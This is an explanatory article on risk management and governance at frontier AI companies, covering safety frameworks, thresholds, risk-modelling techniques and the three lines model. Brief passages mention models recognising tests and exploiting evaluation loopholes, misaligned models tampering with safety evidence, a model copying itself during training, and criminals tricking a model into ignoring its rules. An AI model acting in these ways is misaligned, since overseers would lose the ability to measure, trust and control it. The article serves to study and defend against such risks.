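# Risk management and risk governance in AI companies

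## What risk management and risk governance are

Risk management is the repeated work of finding, estimating, judging, reducing and monitoring risks. Risk governance is the set of roles, powers, reporting lines and checks that determine who does this work, who decides what to do about the results and who is accountable for them. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have practised both for decades. Frontier AI companies, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability, began to publish rules for the most severe risks of their technology only in 2023. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each has a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tracks, what triggers safeguards and who makes the decisions.

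### The basic terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in its general guidelines, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018). The definition is abstract because it has to fit any organisation and any goal, and it covers unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones. AI companies mostly use the word more narrowly, to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

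A café with a deep fryer illustrates the other terms. The hot oil is a hazard, meaning a source of potential harm. The risk depends on how likely the oil is to burn a cook or start a fire, and how bad that would be. The lid, the fire blanket and the thermostat that cuts the power are safeguards, which ISO calls "controls". ISO notes that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place is the residual risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a reprint of ISO's full vocabulary, notes that residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified. In the café, this could be the risk from an unnoticed hairline crack in the fryer.

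The kitchen manager is the risk owner if she has both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. A manager who would be blamed for a fire but may not switch off the fryer on a busy Saturday is not the risk owner. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that the café is willing to take on or keep. For example, it might accept a small burn now and then, but no fire that could reach the flats upstairs. The tenants there would suffer from such a fire but have no part in setting that limit. Assurance is evidence, from someone not responsible for the work, that the whole arrangement functions as claimed. An electrician from outside the kitchen can provide it by testing the thermostat, but the cook can't provide it by saying the thermostat is fine.

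Checking a fryer's oil each morning is risk management, while deciding who may shut the fryer down and who finds out whether the checks happen is risk governance. ISO's guidelines make a similar division, with one chapter on leadership, roles, authority and resources and another on the process of assessing, treating and monitoring risks. Risk management can fail while governance works, and vice versa. A company may run excellent tests but give the results to someone who has no power to delay a launch, or it may have a strong board that never sees a candid test result.

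In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that governance was a weakness at these companies because they did not seem to follow best practices from other industries. He thought that some AI problems need new techniques, but that companies should adopt existing roles and checks before inventing new ones.

### The risks that the frameworks cover

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Four kinds of danger recur across the frameworks.

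- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The lower of two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **Cyberattack.** The concern in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is that a model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
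- **Loss of control.** People may become unable to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Automated AI research.** Models may take over so much of the work of AI researchers that progress speeds up sharply and the other dangers arrive sooner.

Anthropic will treat the last of these thresholds as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup.

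Companies cover different risks. OpenAI and Google add harmful manipulation, such as election interference. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattack, though METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed cyber operations among the subjects of an earlier version. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) Companies differ even more on how severe a harm must be to count, so two of them can both promise to keep catastrophic risk low but mean events of very different size. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

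### Why a frontier AI company is an awkward case

AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Schuett writes that as developers train larger models on more data, new abilities can emerge that nobody intended or predicted, and some of these may be dangerous. He also notes that researchers dispute whether such jumps are a basic feature of larger models. The dispute has limited importance for risk management, because even an ability that grows smoothly will go unnoticed if nobody tests for it.

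The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes acted as if the model had. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies applied the same reasoning in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons.

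Harm can also come before any release, so a single check just before launch comes too late for some of the risks that AI companies themselves describe. A thief can steal a model from the company's computers, and a model used inside the company can do damage there. Anthropic expects misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, to pose a danger first where they are heavily used within AI companies. Such a model might influence how the company trains its successor, or tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge safety. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are highly capable at AI research. The extension is partial, because Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the residual risk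 of misuse to an acceptable level before outside deployment, but not before internal use.

The people who judge a model work for the company that makes it, and that company is under pressure to keep up with its competitors. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) describes companies and countries as running a race without rules or a clear finish line. This pressure has already changed one framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

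Anthropic argues that total risk depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Google reasons similarly when deciding whether a risk is acceptable: if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the extra risk from releasing its own is likely low. This argument may well be sound for one company deciding alone, but every company in the race can use it at the same time, and then no company's limit holds. Anthropic concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate.

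### How safety frameworks arose

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how that version paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and how Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined afterwards. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve addressed accountability in some way, but only eight stated conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier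 AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

In 2025 the voluntary practice began to turn into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a European Union code of practice has similar provisions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) think California's choices in implementing the act are important for AI governance well beyond the state. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. Companies can still change the voluntary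 documents easily. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August, after a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The bodies in a typical company

Titles differ between companies, and few companies have all the bodies in the table below. The table is ordered roughly from the people closest to the model to those furthest from it.

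| Who | Part in managing risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and product teams | Train models, build products and apply many of the safeguards | Engineers who train a new model |
| Safety, security and compliance teams | Test for dangerous abilities, assess safeguards and challenge the teams above | The in-house experts who draft Anthropic's risk reports |
| Review body | Examines the evidence, then advises or decides | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
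| Chief executive and senior managers | Accept or refuse the residual risk | Anthropic's chief executive, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board of directors | Oversees management, often through a committee | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Internal audit | Checks whether risk management works and reports to the board, independently of management | The team that Schuett proposes |
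| Outside reviewers | Examine the company's evidence and reasoning from outside | The external reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports |

A body's place on this map does not show how much power it has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal role in approving decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the company's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release.

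Anthropic's process for risk reports shows how risk management and risk governance connect. In-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for gaps in the method and the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development or release. After deciding, they share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger relatively small, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, rather than only being informed after the decision.

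## The risk management process, from finding a risk to deciding on it

Before a company can accept or refuse a risk, it has to find the risk, estimate it and compare it with a limit. Standards bodies describe this work as a cycle, because people often have to repeat earlier steps once they know more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows ISO's order of planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a similar cycle for AI developers, borrowing from aviation and nuclear power.

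A hypothetical example shows what each step involves. A company is planning a model that will be good at writing code. Its safety staff worry that criminals will use the model to break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

### The steps of the cycle

A company begins planning by identifying what the model is for, how else people might foreseeably use it, and who could be harmed. It should finish with written criteria for how much risk is acceptable. In the hospital case, the company would have to record that criminals, as well as the programmers it hopes to serve, want working code. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

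In the identification step, staff turn this outline into a list of risks and write a step-by-step scenario for each serious one. They start from published catalogues of AI risks. Campos and colleagues would let a company leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the company would have to record its reasons. Testers from inside and outside the company then search for dangers that no catalogue contains. They might find that a model able to read very long documents can help with a biological weapon by using material the user supplies, even if it learned nothing relevant in training. The company would then have to redo any assessment that considered only what the model had learned in training.

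In the analysis step, staff use evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm in each scenario is. Test scores are only part of that evidence. A test may show that the model can write code for breaking into a network, but the risk to hospitals also depends on how many gangs would use it, how well hospitals defend themselves and what happens to patients when the records are locked. Staff can assess these factors using incident reports, usage records and expert judgement. They need to estimate both the risk without safeguards and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

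At the evaluation step, managers compare the estimate with the criteria from planning and either accept the risk or send it on for treatment. A company can evaluate every risk separately and still not know the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often lack a method for adding risks together. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model.

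In treatment, the company chooses safeguards, puts them in place and estimates the risk again. It then evaluates the new estimate, and repeats the process until the risk is acceptable or it gives up the project. Safety engineers first try to make the product itself harmless, then add guards, and rely on instructions to users only as a last resort, since people ignore instructions. For an AI model, the first option could mean filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as producing abuse.

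During monitoring, the company uses new test results, usage data and incident reports to check whether its earlier estimates still hold. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. They also want tests repeated at fixed intervals, because better tools and prompts can make an old model more capable. If the model were involved in a series of attacks on hospitals, staff would return to the analysis. The company keeps the results in a risk register, a running record of each risk, its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the plan for dealing with it.

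Most of this work can happen before the main training run. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and commercial pressure to cut corners grows as a release date approaches. Developers can also forecast roughly how capable a model will be from the resources they put into training, although they still have to measure the finished model. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release and 94% that they should do so before training. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as or better than people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.)

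### Turning a limit into measurements

An engineer cannot directly measure whether a model has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. Campos and colleagues therefore translate a risk threshold, which they call a risk tolerance, into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a stand-in for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a stand-in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that they block. The company links the two with a rule that if the danger score reaches a certain level, the safeguard score must reach a corresponding level. Fixing any two of the tolerated risk, the danger score and the safeguard score determines the third. If the company cannot make its safeguards strong enough, it must pause development.

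In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer must protect a model against theft to a specified level when it scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The aim is to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) later rejected Cybench as an indicator because top scores had already reached about 93%, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong models.

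Protecting a model from theft also does not stop a criminal from opening an account and misusing it. Campos and colleagues therefore ask for a separate indicator of how well safeguards work in use, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around them. For models with very dangerous abilities, they add a third kind of indicator, which would measure positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could provide strong evidence of this for large language models.

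The scheme depends on the link between test scores and harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a gang's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Results on a test made of such tasks would then indicate real-world risk. They acknowledge that establishing these links is still difficult.

### Three ways to map one risk

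Koessler and Schuett reviewed more than 100 risk assessment techniques, many from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and picked ten that AI companies could use. Three well-known techniques produce quite different analyses of the hospital attack.

**A fault tree** works backwards. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and asks what would have to happen for it to occur, joining the causes with AND where all of them are necessary and OR where any one is enough. The technique had its first large-scale use, alongside event trees, in an American study of reactor safety in 1975, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. (An event tree works forwards, from a first failure to its possible outcomes.)

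In the hospital case, the gang must get into the network AND spread through it. It can get in by fooling an employee with a fake email OR by exploiting a software flaw. Suppose the email works 30% of the time and the flaw 20% of the time, independently. The gang then gets in 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%, of the time. If it spreads in a quarter of those cases, the attack succeeds 11% of the time. If the AI model writes more convincing emails, which work 45% of the time, the gang gets in 56% of the time and the attack succeeds 14% of the time. The model has then raised the attack's chance of success by 3 percentage points.

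Small changes to these invented figures change the result a lot. If the better emails work only 35% of the time, the AI model adds 1 point. If they work 45% of the time and the AI model also raises the gang's chance of spreading from 25% to 30%, it adds almost 6 points. This second case is realistic, because an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. A risk model maps the routes from a hazard to a harm, often with a probability for each step. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Checking how the inputs vary together soon becomes laborious, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form forty-five.

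**A bow-tie diagram** puts the unwanted event in the middle, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards on the lines between them. Here the event could be a gang getting the model's help with a break-in. On the left, the gang might use a stolen account, trick the model into ignoring its rules or steal the model itself. The safeguards against these are identity checks, filters and secure storage. On the right are locked records, cancelled operations and a ransom payment. The company can limit these by spotting the activity, suspending the account and warning the hospital, and the hospital can restore its records from backups.

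The bow tie shows that the risk depends partly on safeguards the AI company does not control. A fault tree can also include failed safeguards, but a missing one is easier to see in a bow tie. Koessler and Schuett also apply the technique to a model that copies itself during training. Preventive safeguards would include keeping the model off outside networks and requiring more than one person to authorise access. Automatic searches for copies would limit the damage afterwards. Koessler and Schuett warn that companies must guard such diagrams closely because an attacker could use them to find weak points.

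In **scenario analysis**, the analyst explores how the world around the model might change by combining a few driving forces. For the hospital, two forces that matter are whether criminals can download an equally capable model elsewhere and whether hospitals improve their defences, which makes four possible futures. In the two where hospitals stay weak, the company's safeguards matter a great deal if no rival model is available. If one is freely available, patients are in serious danger and the safeguards do little to protect them. The technique yields no probability, and Koessler and Schuett found little evidence that scenarios developed in this way come true, but it helps a company prepare for several futures and notice early which one is arriving.

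They think fault trees and event trees are probably too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because these diagrams treat each event as either happening or not, and causes as running in one direction. Bow tie diagrams also treat causes this way. None of the three can show feedback loops, such as when competition makes companies less careful and this makes competition fiercer.

Experts often have to estimate the probabilities. In the Delphi technique, experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. They then see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts of measurable quantities, this tends to be more accurate than either a simple average or an open discussion. Evidence on long-term forecasts is thin. Koessler and Schuett found only one study, on the American mental health profession, in which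 participants correctly judged 14 of 18 developments over 30 years, and an unprecedented AI disaster is harder to forecast.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Once a company has estimated a risk, it needs a threshold to compare the estimate with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts the capability thresholds in most frameworks with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In the hospital case, a capability threshold might be that the model can carry out every step of a network break-in without human help, while a risk threshold might be that the model must not cause more than one additional successful attack in a hundred years.

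Companies have a good reason for relying on capability thresholds: they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate harm. The weakness is that an ability only shows that harm is possible. A model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if no criminal can reach it, while a less capable one could do more damage if anybody can download it. (Lawmakers also use thresholds for the computing power that goes into training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Koessler and colleagues consider these suitable only for picking out models that need a closer look.)

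Capability thresholds also differ between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026. In tests that Anterola and colleagues compare, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" level and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview crossed none despite its higher success rate. Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

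Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Staff use that level as their day-to-day capability threshold.

A company that sets a firm risk limit before it sees the estimate cannot decide afterwards that whatever number came out is fine. Stating the limit in deaths or dollars also gives different dangers a common unit. Without one, a company may be strict about biological weapons and lax about cyberattacks without meaning to be. The main objection is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably yet. A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack,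 which would make it harder for any one person to skew the total.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits on risk for decades. In American civil aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

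Koessler and colleagues describe two limits in United Kingdom nuclear regulation. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, industries commonly apply a rule that the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

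These figures are partly political choices. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Many regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. A limit also means little unless it specifies what it covers. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which looked more than three times as lenient but allowed about the same total risk.

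AI frameworks mostly describe their levels in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists OpenAI's levels as High and Critical, and Meta's as Moderate, High and Critical. Nvidia scores its models from 1 to 5, but these scores are grades, not probabilities. California and New York law give figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define only how severe a harm must be to count, not how likely it may be.

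Part of the explanation is technical. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but a general-purpose model can cause harm in ways nobody has listed, and there are few past disasters to count. It is also hard to choose a unit for measuring the risk, such as the flight-hours used in aviation or the plant-years used in nuclear power. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a limit per year, but note that someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help.

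The other part is who has the authority to set the limit. The Federal Aviation Administration sets it for American aviation, while AI companies largely choose their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that acceptable levels are especially hard to set for risks with wide effects on society, and that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Companies therefore decide without any public mandate how much danger other people should bear, and the decision is less visible when they don't publish a number.

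### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Twenty gangs a year try to lock a hospital's records. The new model raises each gang's chance of success by 3 percentage points, as in the fault tree above. Without safeguards, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 a year, or three every five years.

Safeguards that prevent 90% of these attacks leave a residual risk of 0.06 a year, or roughly one extra attack every 17 years. If the company's limit is 0.01 a year, or one per century, the residual risk is six times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards must prevent about 98.3% of the attacks (1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.6).

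The figure of 3 points was a guess, and small changes made the fault tree's result range from 1 to almost 6 points. The table shows how the answer changes across that range.

| Added chance of success per gang | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must prevent | Share that may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 3 points | 0.6 | 98.3% | 1 in 60 |
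| 6 points | 1.2 | 99.2% | 1 in 120 |

The requirement ranges from 95% to 99.2%, and the last column shows that the upper figure allows only a sixth as many failures as the lower one. If the company builds safeguards for the first row and the third row turns out to be true, it can expect 0.06 extra attacks a year, again six times its limit. An error in the number of gangs would have the same effect. When the inputs are this uncertain, the company should design for the pessimistic end of the range, or restrict access to the model until it knows more. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for this reason, though Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often fail to include one.

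The stricter requirement is also harder to verify. If testers make realistic, independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail, it would take about 60 attempts to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 would succeed, and about 360 to be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 120 would. Real attackers also learn from one another's failures, so even a perfect test record would tend to overstate how well the safeguards work.

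The calculation covers only marginal risk, which is the risk this model adds to what was there before. If the company compares each new model with a world that already contains its previous ones, five releases could each stay within the limit of 0.01 and together add 0.05. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A company can avoid it by keeping the same baseline for every model, or by also setting a limit for the total.

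### Whether such numbers inform or mislead

Researchers have begun to do this kind of calculation with real data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. The analyst defines scenarios, builds a risk model for each, estimates the harm without AI, chooses indicators such as test scores, estimates how much AI adds, and combines the results. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated what AI adds for only one of the nine, and the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom worked on these papers, consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI, especially as the systems get better at recognising when they are being assessed.

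Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from each of ten kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the results. They estimate that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public would cause about $68 billion of additional harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

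They acknowledge that these figures are uncertain. They chose most of the inputs themselves, and their starting estimate of cybercrime's present cost, $500 billion a year, could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. Their finding that public release would exceed $1 billion a year holds across that whole range, but their finding on access for vetted customers depends on the figures chosen. Even the first finding needs care, because the $1 billion comes from a Californian definition that concerns a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as email fraud. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit.

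Supporters of quantification argue that companies accept some level of risk whenever they release an AI model, so they may as well state it and let others check it. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes assumptions and shows which step of an attack is the hardest. Numbers can also help rank safeguards. For example, two risk models may give very different estimates of the damage from cyberattacks, but both may show that identity checks would prevent more of it than a new filter.

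Critics worry about false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare different kinds of risk or divide a budget. Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models are worthwhile with such poor data, since each extra input is another guess. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no one can check these models that way, because the AI catastrophes they cover have not happened and the aim is to prevent them.

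Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what decision the estimate is for. A rough estimate is good enough for choosing between two safeguards, or for finding out that the result depends on one unknown input. It is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because a risk model covers only the scenarios somebody thought of and so tends to understate the total risk. A low estimate therefore deserves more suspicion than a high one, particularly when it comes from a company that wants to release the model.

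Koessler and colleagues similarly want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, until estimates improve. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the release.

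## Dividing responsibility: the three lines model

The people who built an AI model usually know the most about it, and they often want to release it. A company needs their knowledge to manage risk, but it also needs someone else to question their conclusions. The three lines model, which is most common in banking, divides these duties among the teams that do risky work, specialists who support and challenge those teams, and independent internal auditors.

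### The model and its 2026 update

*The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020) sorts the people in an organisation by their part in managing risk. People in first-line roles deliver the products and services, and manage the risks that come with them. People in second-line roles bring extra expertise to help the first line, monitor how well it manages risk and challenge it when it does so badly. The third line, internal audit, reports to the governing body, usually a board of directors, and examines whether the whole system works. The board decides how much risk the organisation will take, delegates the work to management and answers to outsiders for the result.

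In a chain of cafés, the kitchen manager who runs the fryer is in the first line and the company's fire-safety adviser is in the second. An auditor who checks whether the adviser's visits take place is in the third. The kitchen manager still owns the fire risk after the adviser visits, because advice never transfers responsibility under the model.

Only the auditors are strictly independent. The IIA regards second-line staff as part of management and "never fully independent" from it, even if their leader reports directly to the board. Auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires their chief. They make no management decisions and must not give assurance on work they are responsible for or recently were. The first two lines are separated less strictly. Because they are roles rather than departments, one team, or even one person, may hold duties in both.

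The IIA replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026 with a new text, published on its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, says the core is unchanged but there is more guidance on accountability, independence and coordination. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells risk management software, also finds little new in the text. Protecht is warier of a companion statement on enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together, because it could extend auditors' role into work that risk teams normally do. Roughly 32% of internal audit leaders already have at least some second-line involvement, according to the IIA's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy Between Internal Audit and Risk Management*.

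In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk specialist Norman Marks objects that the new definition of the second line is too broad, because almost anyone who offers "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" now fits it, including the finance department. He also recalls asking IIA leaders about the purpose of the first version in 2013. They said they wanted to explain how internal auditors relate to everyone else, and did not intend it as a design for organisations to adopt. Proposals for AI companies do use it as a design, so they have to settle many details that the IIA leaves open.

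### Who does what in an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) puts research and product teams in the first line. Responsibility starts with the researcher who leads a project or the manager in charge of a product, and rises through middle managers to one senior executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility at the top between two executives, because each can then leave a problem to the other.

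The second line centres on a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for risk management across the company. This person leads the central risk function, a team that sets common methods, challenges other teams' estimates and reports the company's overall risk to the chief executive and the board. Other managers may own individual risks. For example, a research lead may own the risk that a model helps hackers, while the chief risk officer is responsible for whether the company has a sound process for managing it. The central team is also well placed to add up risks across models and types of danger. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often have no method for doing this.

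Big technology companies already had risk teams when Schuett wrote, but these mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits. He recommends widening their remit rather than creating a separate AI team, which could blur who is responsible. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that frontier developers could maintain distinct AI risk functions. The two recommendations suit different companies. Google has a risk department that could absorb the work, whereas a company that does little except develop AI would be setting up its central and AI risk functions at the same time.

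Safety and security staff are harder to place. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) allows companies to put technical safety and security teams in the second line, next to the risk team. Schuett would generally avoid this because such teams rarely see risk management as their job. He applies a more useful test to lawyers, who belong to the first line if they can make decisions and to the second if they only advise. By the same test, engineers who build a filter against hacking requests are in the first line, and colleagues who assess the filter without controlling it are in the second. A company should therefore assign safety staff to a line by task, even if they all work in one department.

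Internal audit is the third line. Schuett advised technology companies to "bring AI to internal audit" and research labs, which usually had no audit team, to "bring internal audit to AI". Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that internal audit has received far less attention than outside evaluations and safety frameworks.

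### One risk in one week

The hypothetical company from earlier, whose coding model could help criminals lock a hospital's records, plans to release the model in three weeks. It has set a limit of one extra successful attack per century, so no more than about 1 attack in 60 may get past the safeguards.

On Monday, the research lead who owns the risk receives test results showing that the latest version of the model completes a simulated network attack more often than the previous one. She updates the risk register and asks her engineers to strengthen the filter that blocks hacking requests. By Wednesday, the new filter has stopped all 60 attacks they have tried against it.

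The central risk team examines the same evidence on Thursday. An analyst points out that 60 clean tests would be enough for a limit of 1 in 20, but a limit of 1 in 60 requires about 180. Another analyst reads the logs and finds that the testers gave the model an hour for each attack, although a gang could leave it running all weekend. The team tells the research lead that the evidence does not yet support a release. She can run more tests or limit the release to vetted customers. If she rejects both, the chief risk officer takes the disagreement to the chief executive and informs the board.

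That week, the internal auditors review the company's last five releases. They do not test the filter and have no vote on the current release. For each past release, they check whether staff ran the tests listed in the register, whether the risk team's objections received an answer, and whether the person who accepted the residual risk had the authority to do so. They find two unanswered objections and report this to the board. Schuett suggests that auditors could also hire outside testers to find out whether the other two lines have missed a danger.

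This division takes extra time because two groups study the same filter and a third reviews how they did it. Schuett accepts some duplication where the harm could be catastrophic, since missing a risk would be much worse than wasting a week.

### Risks without an owner and teams that judge themselves

Schuett lists several ways gaps in risk management can arise: nobody has the job of managing a risk, two teams each assume the job belongs to the other, or the person responsible lacks the time, knowledge or information to do it.

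In the hospital example, a gang could get into the network with a fake email or through a software flaw. Suppose the AI company has a cyber team that tests whether the model can find software flaws, and a manipulation team that tests whether it can sway voters. Each team assumes the other is testing whether the model can write fake emails, so neither does, and both truthfully report that they have finished their work.

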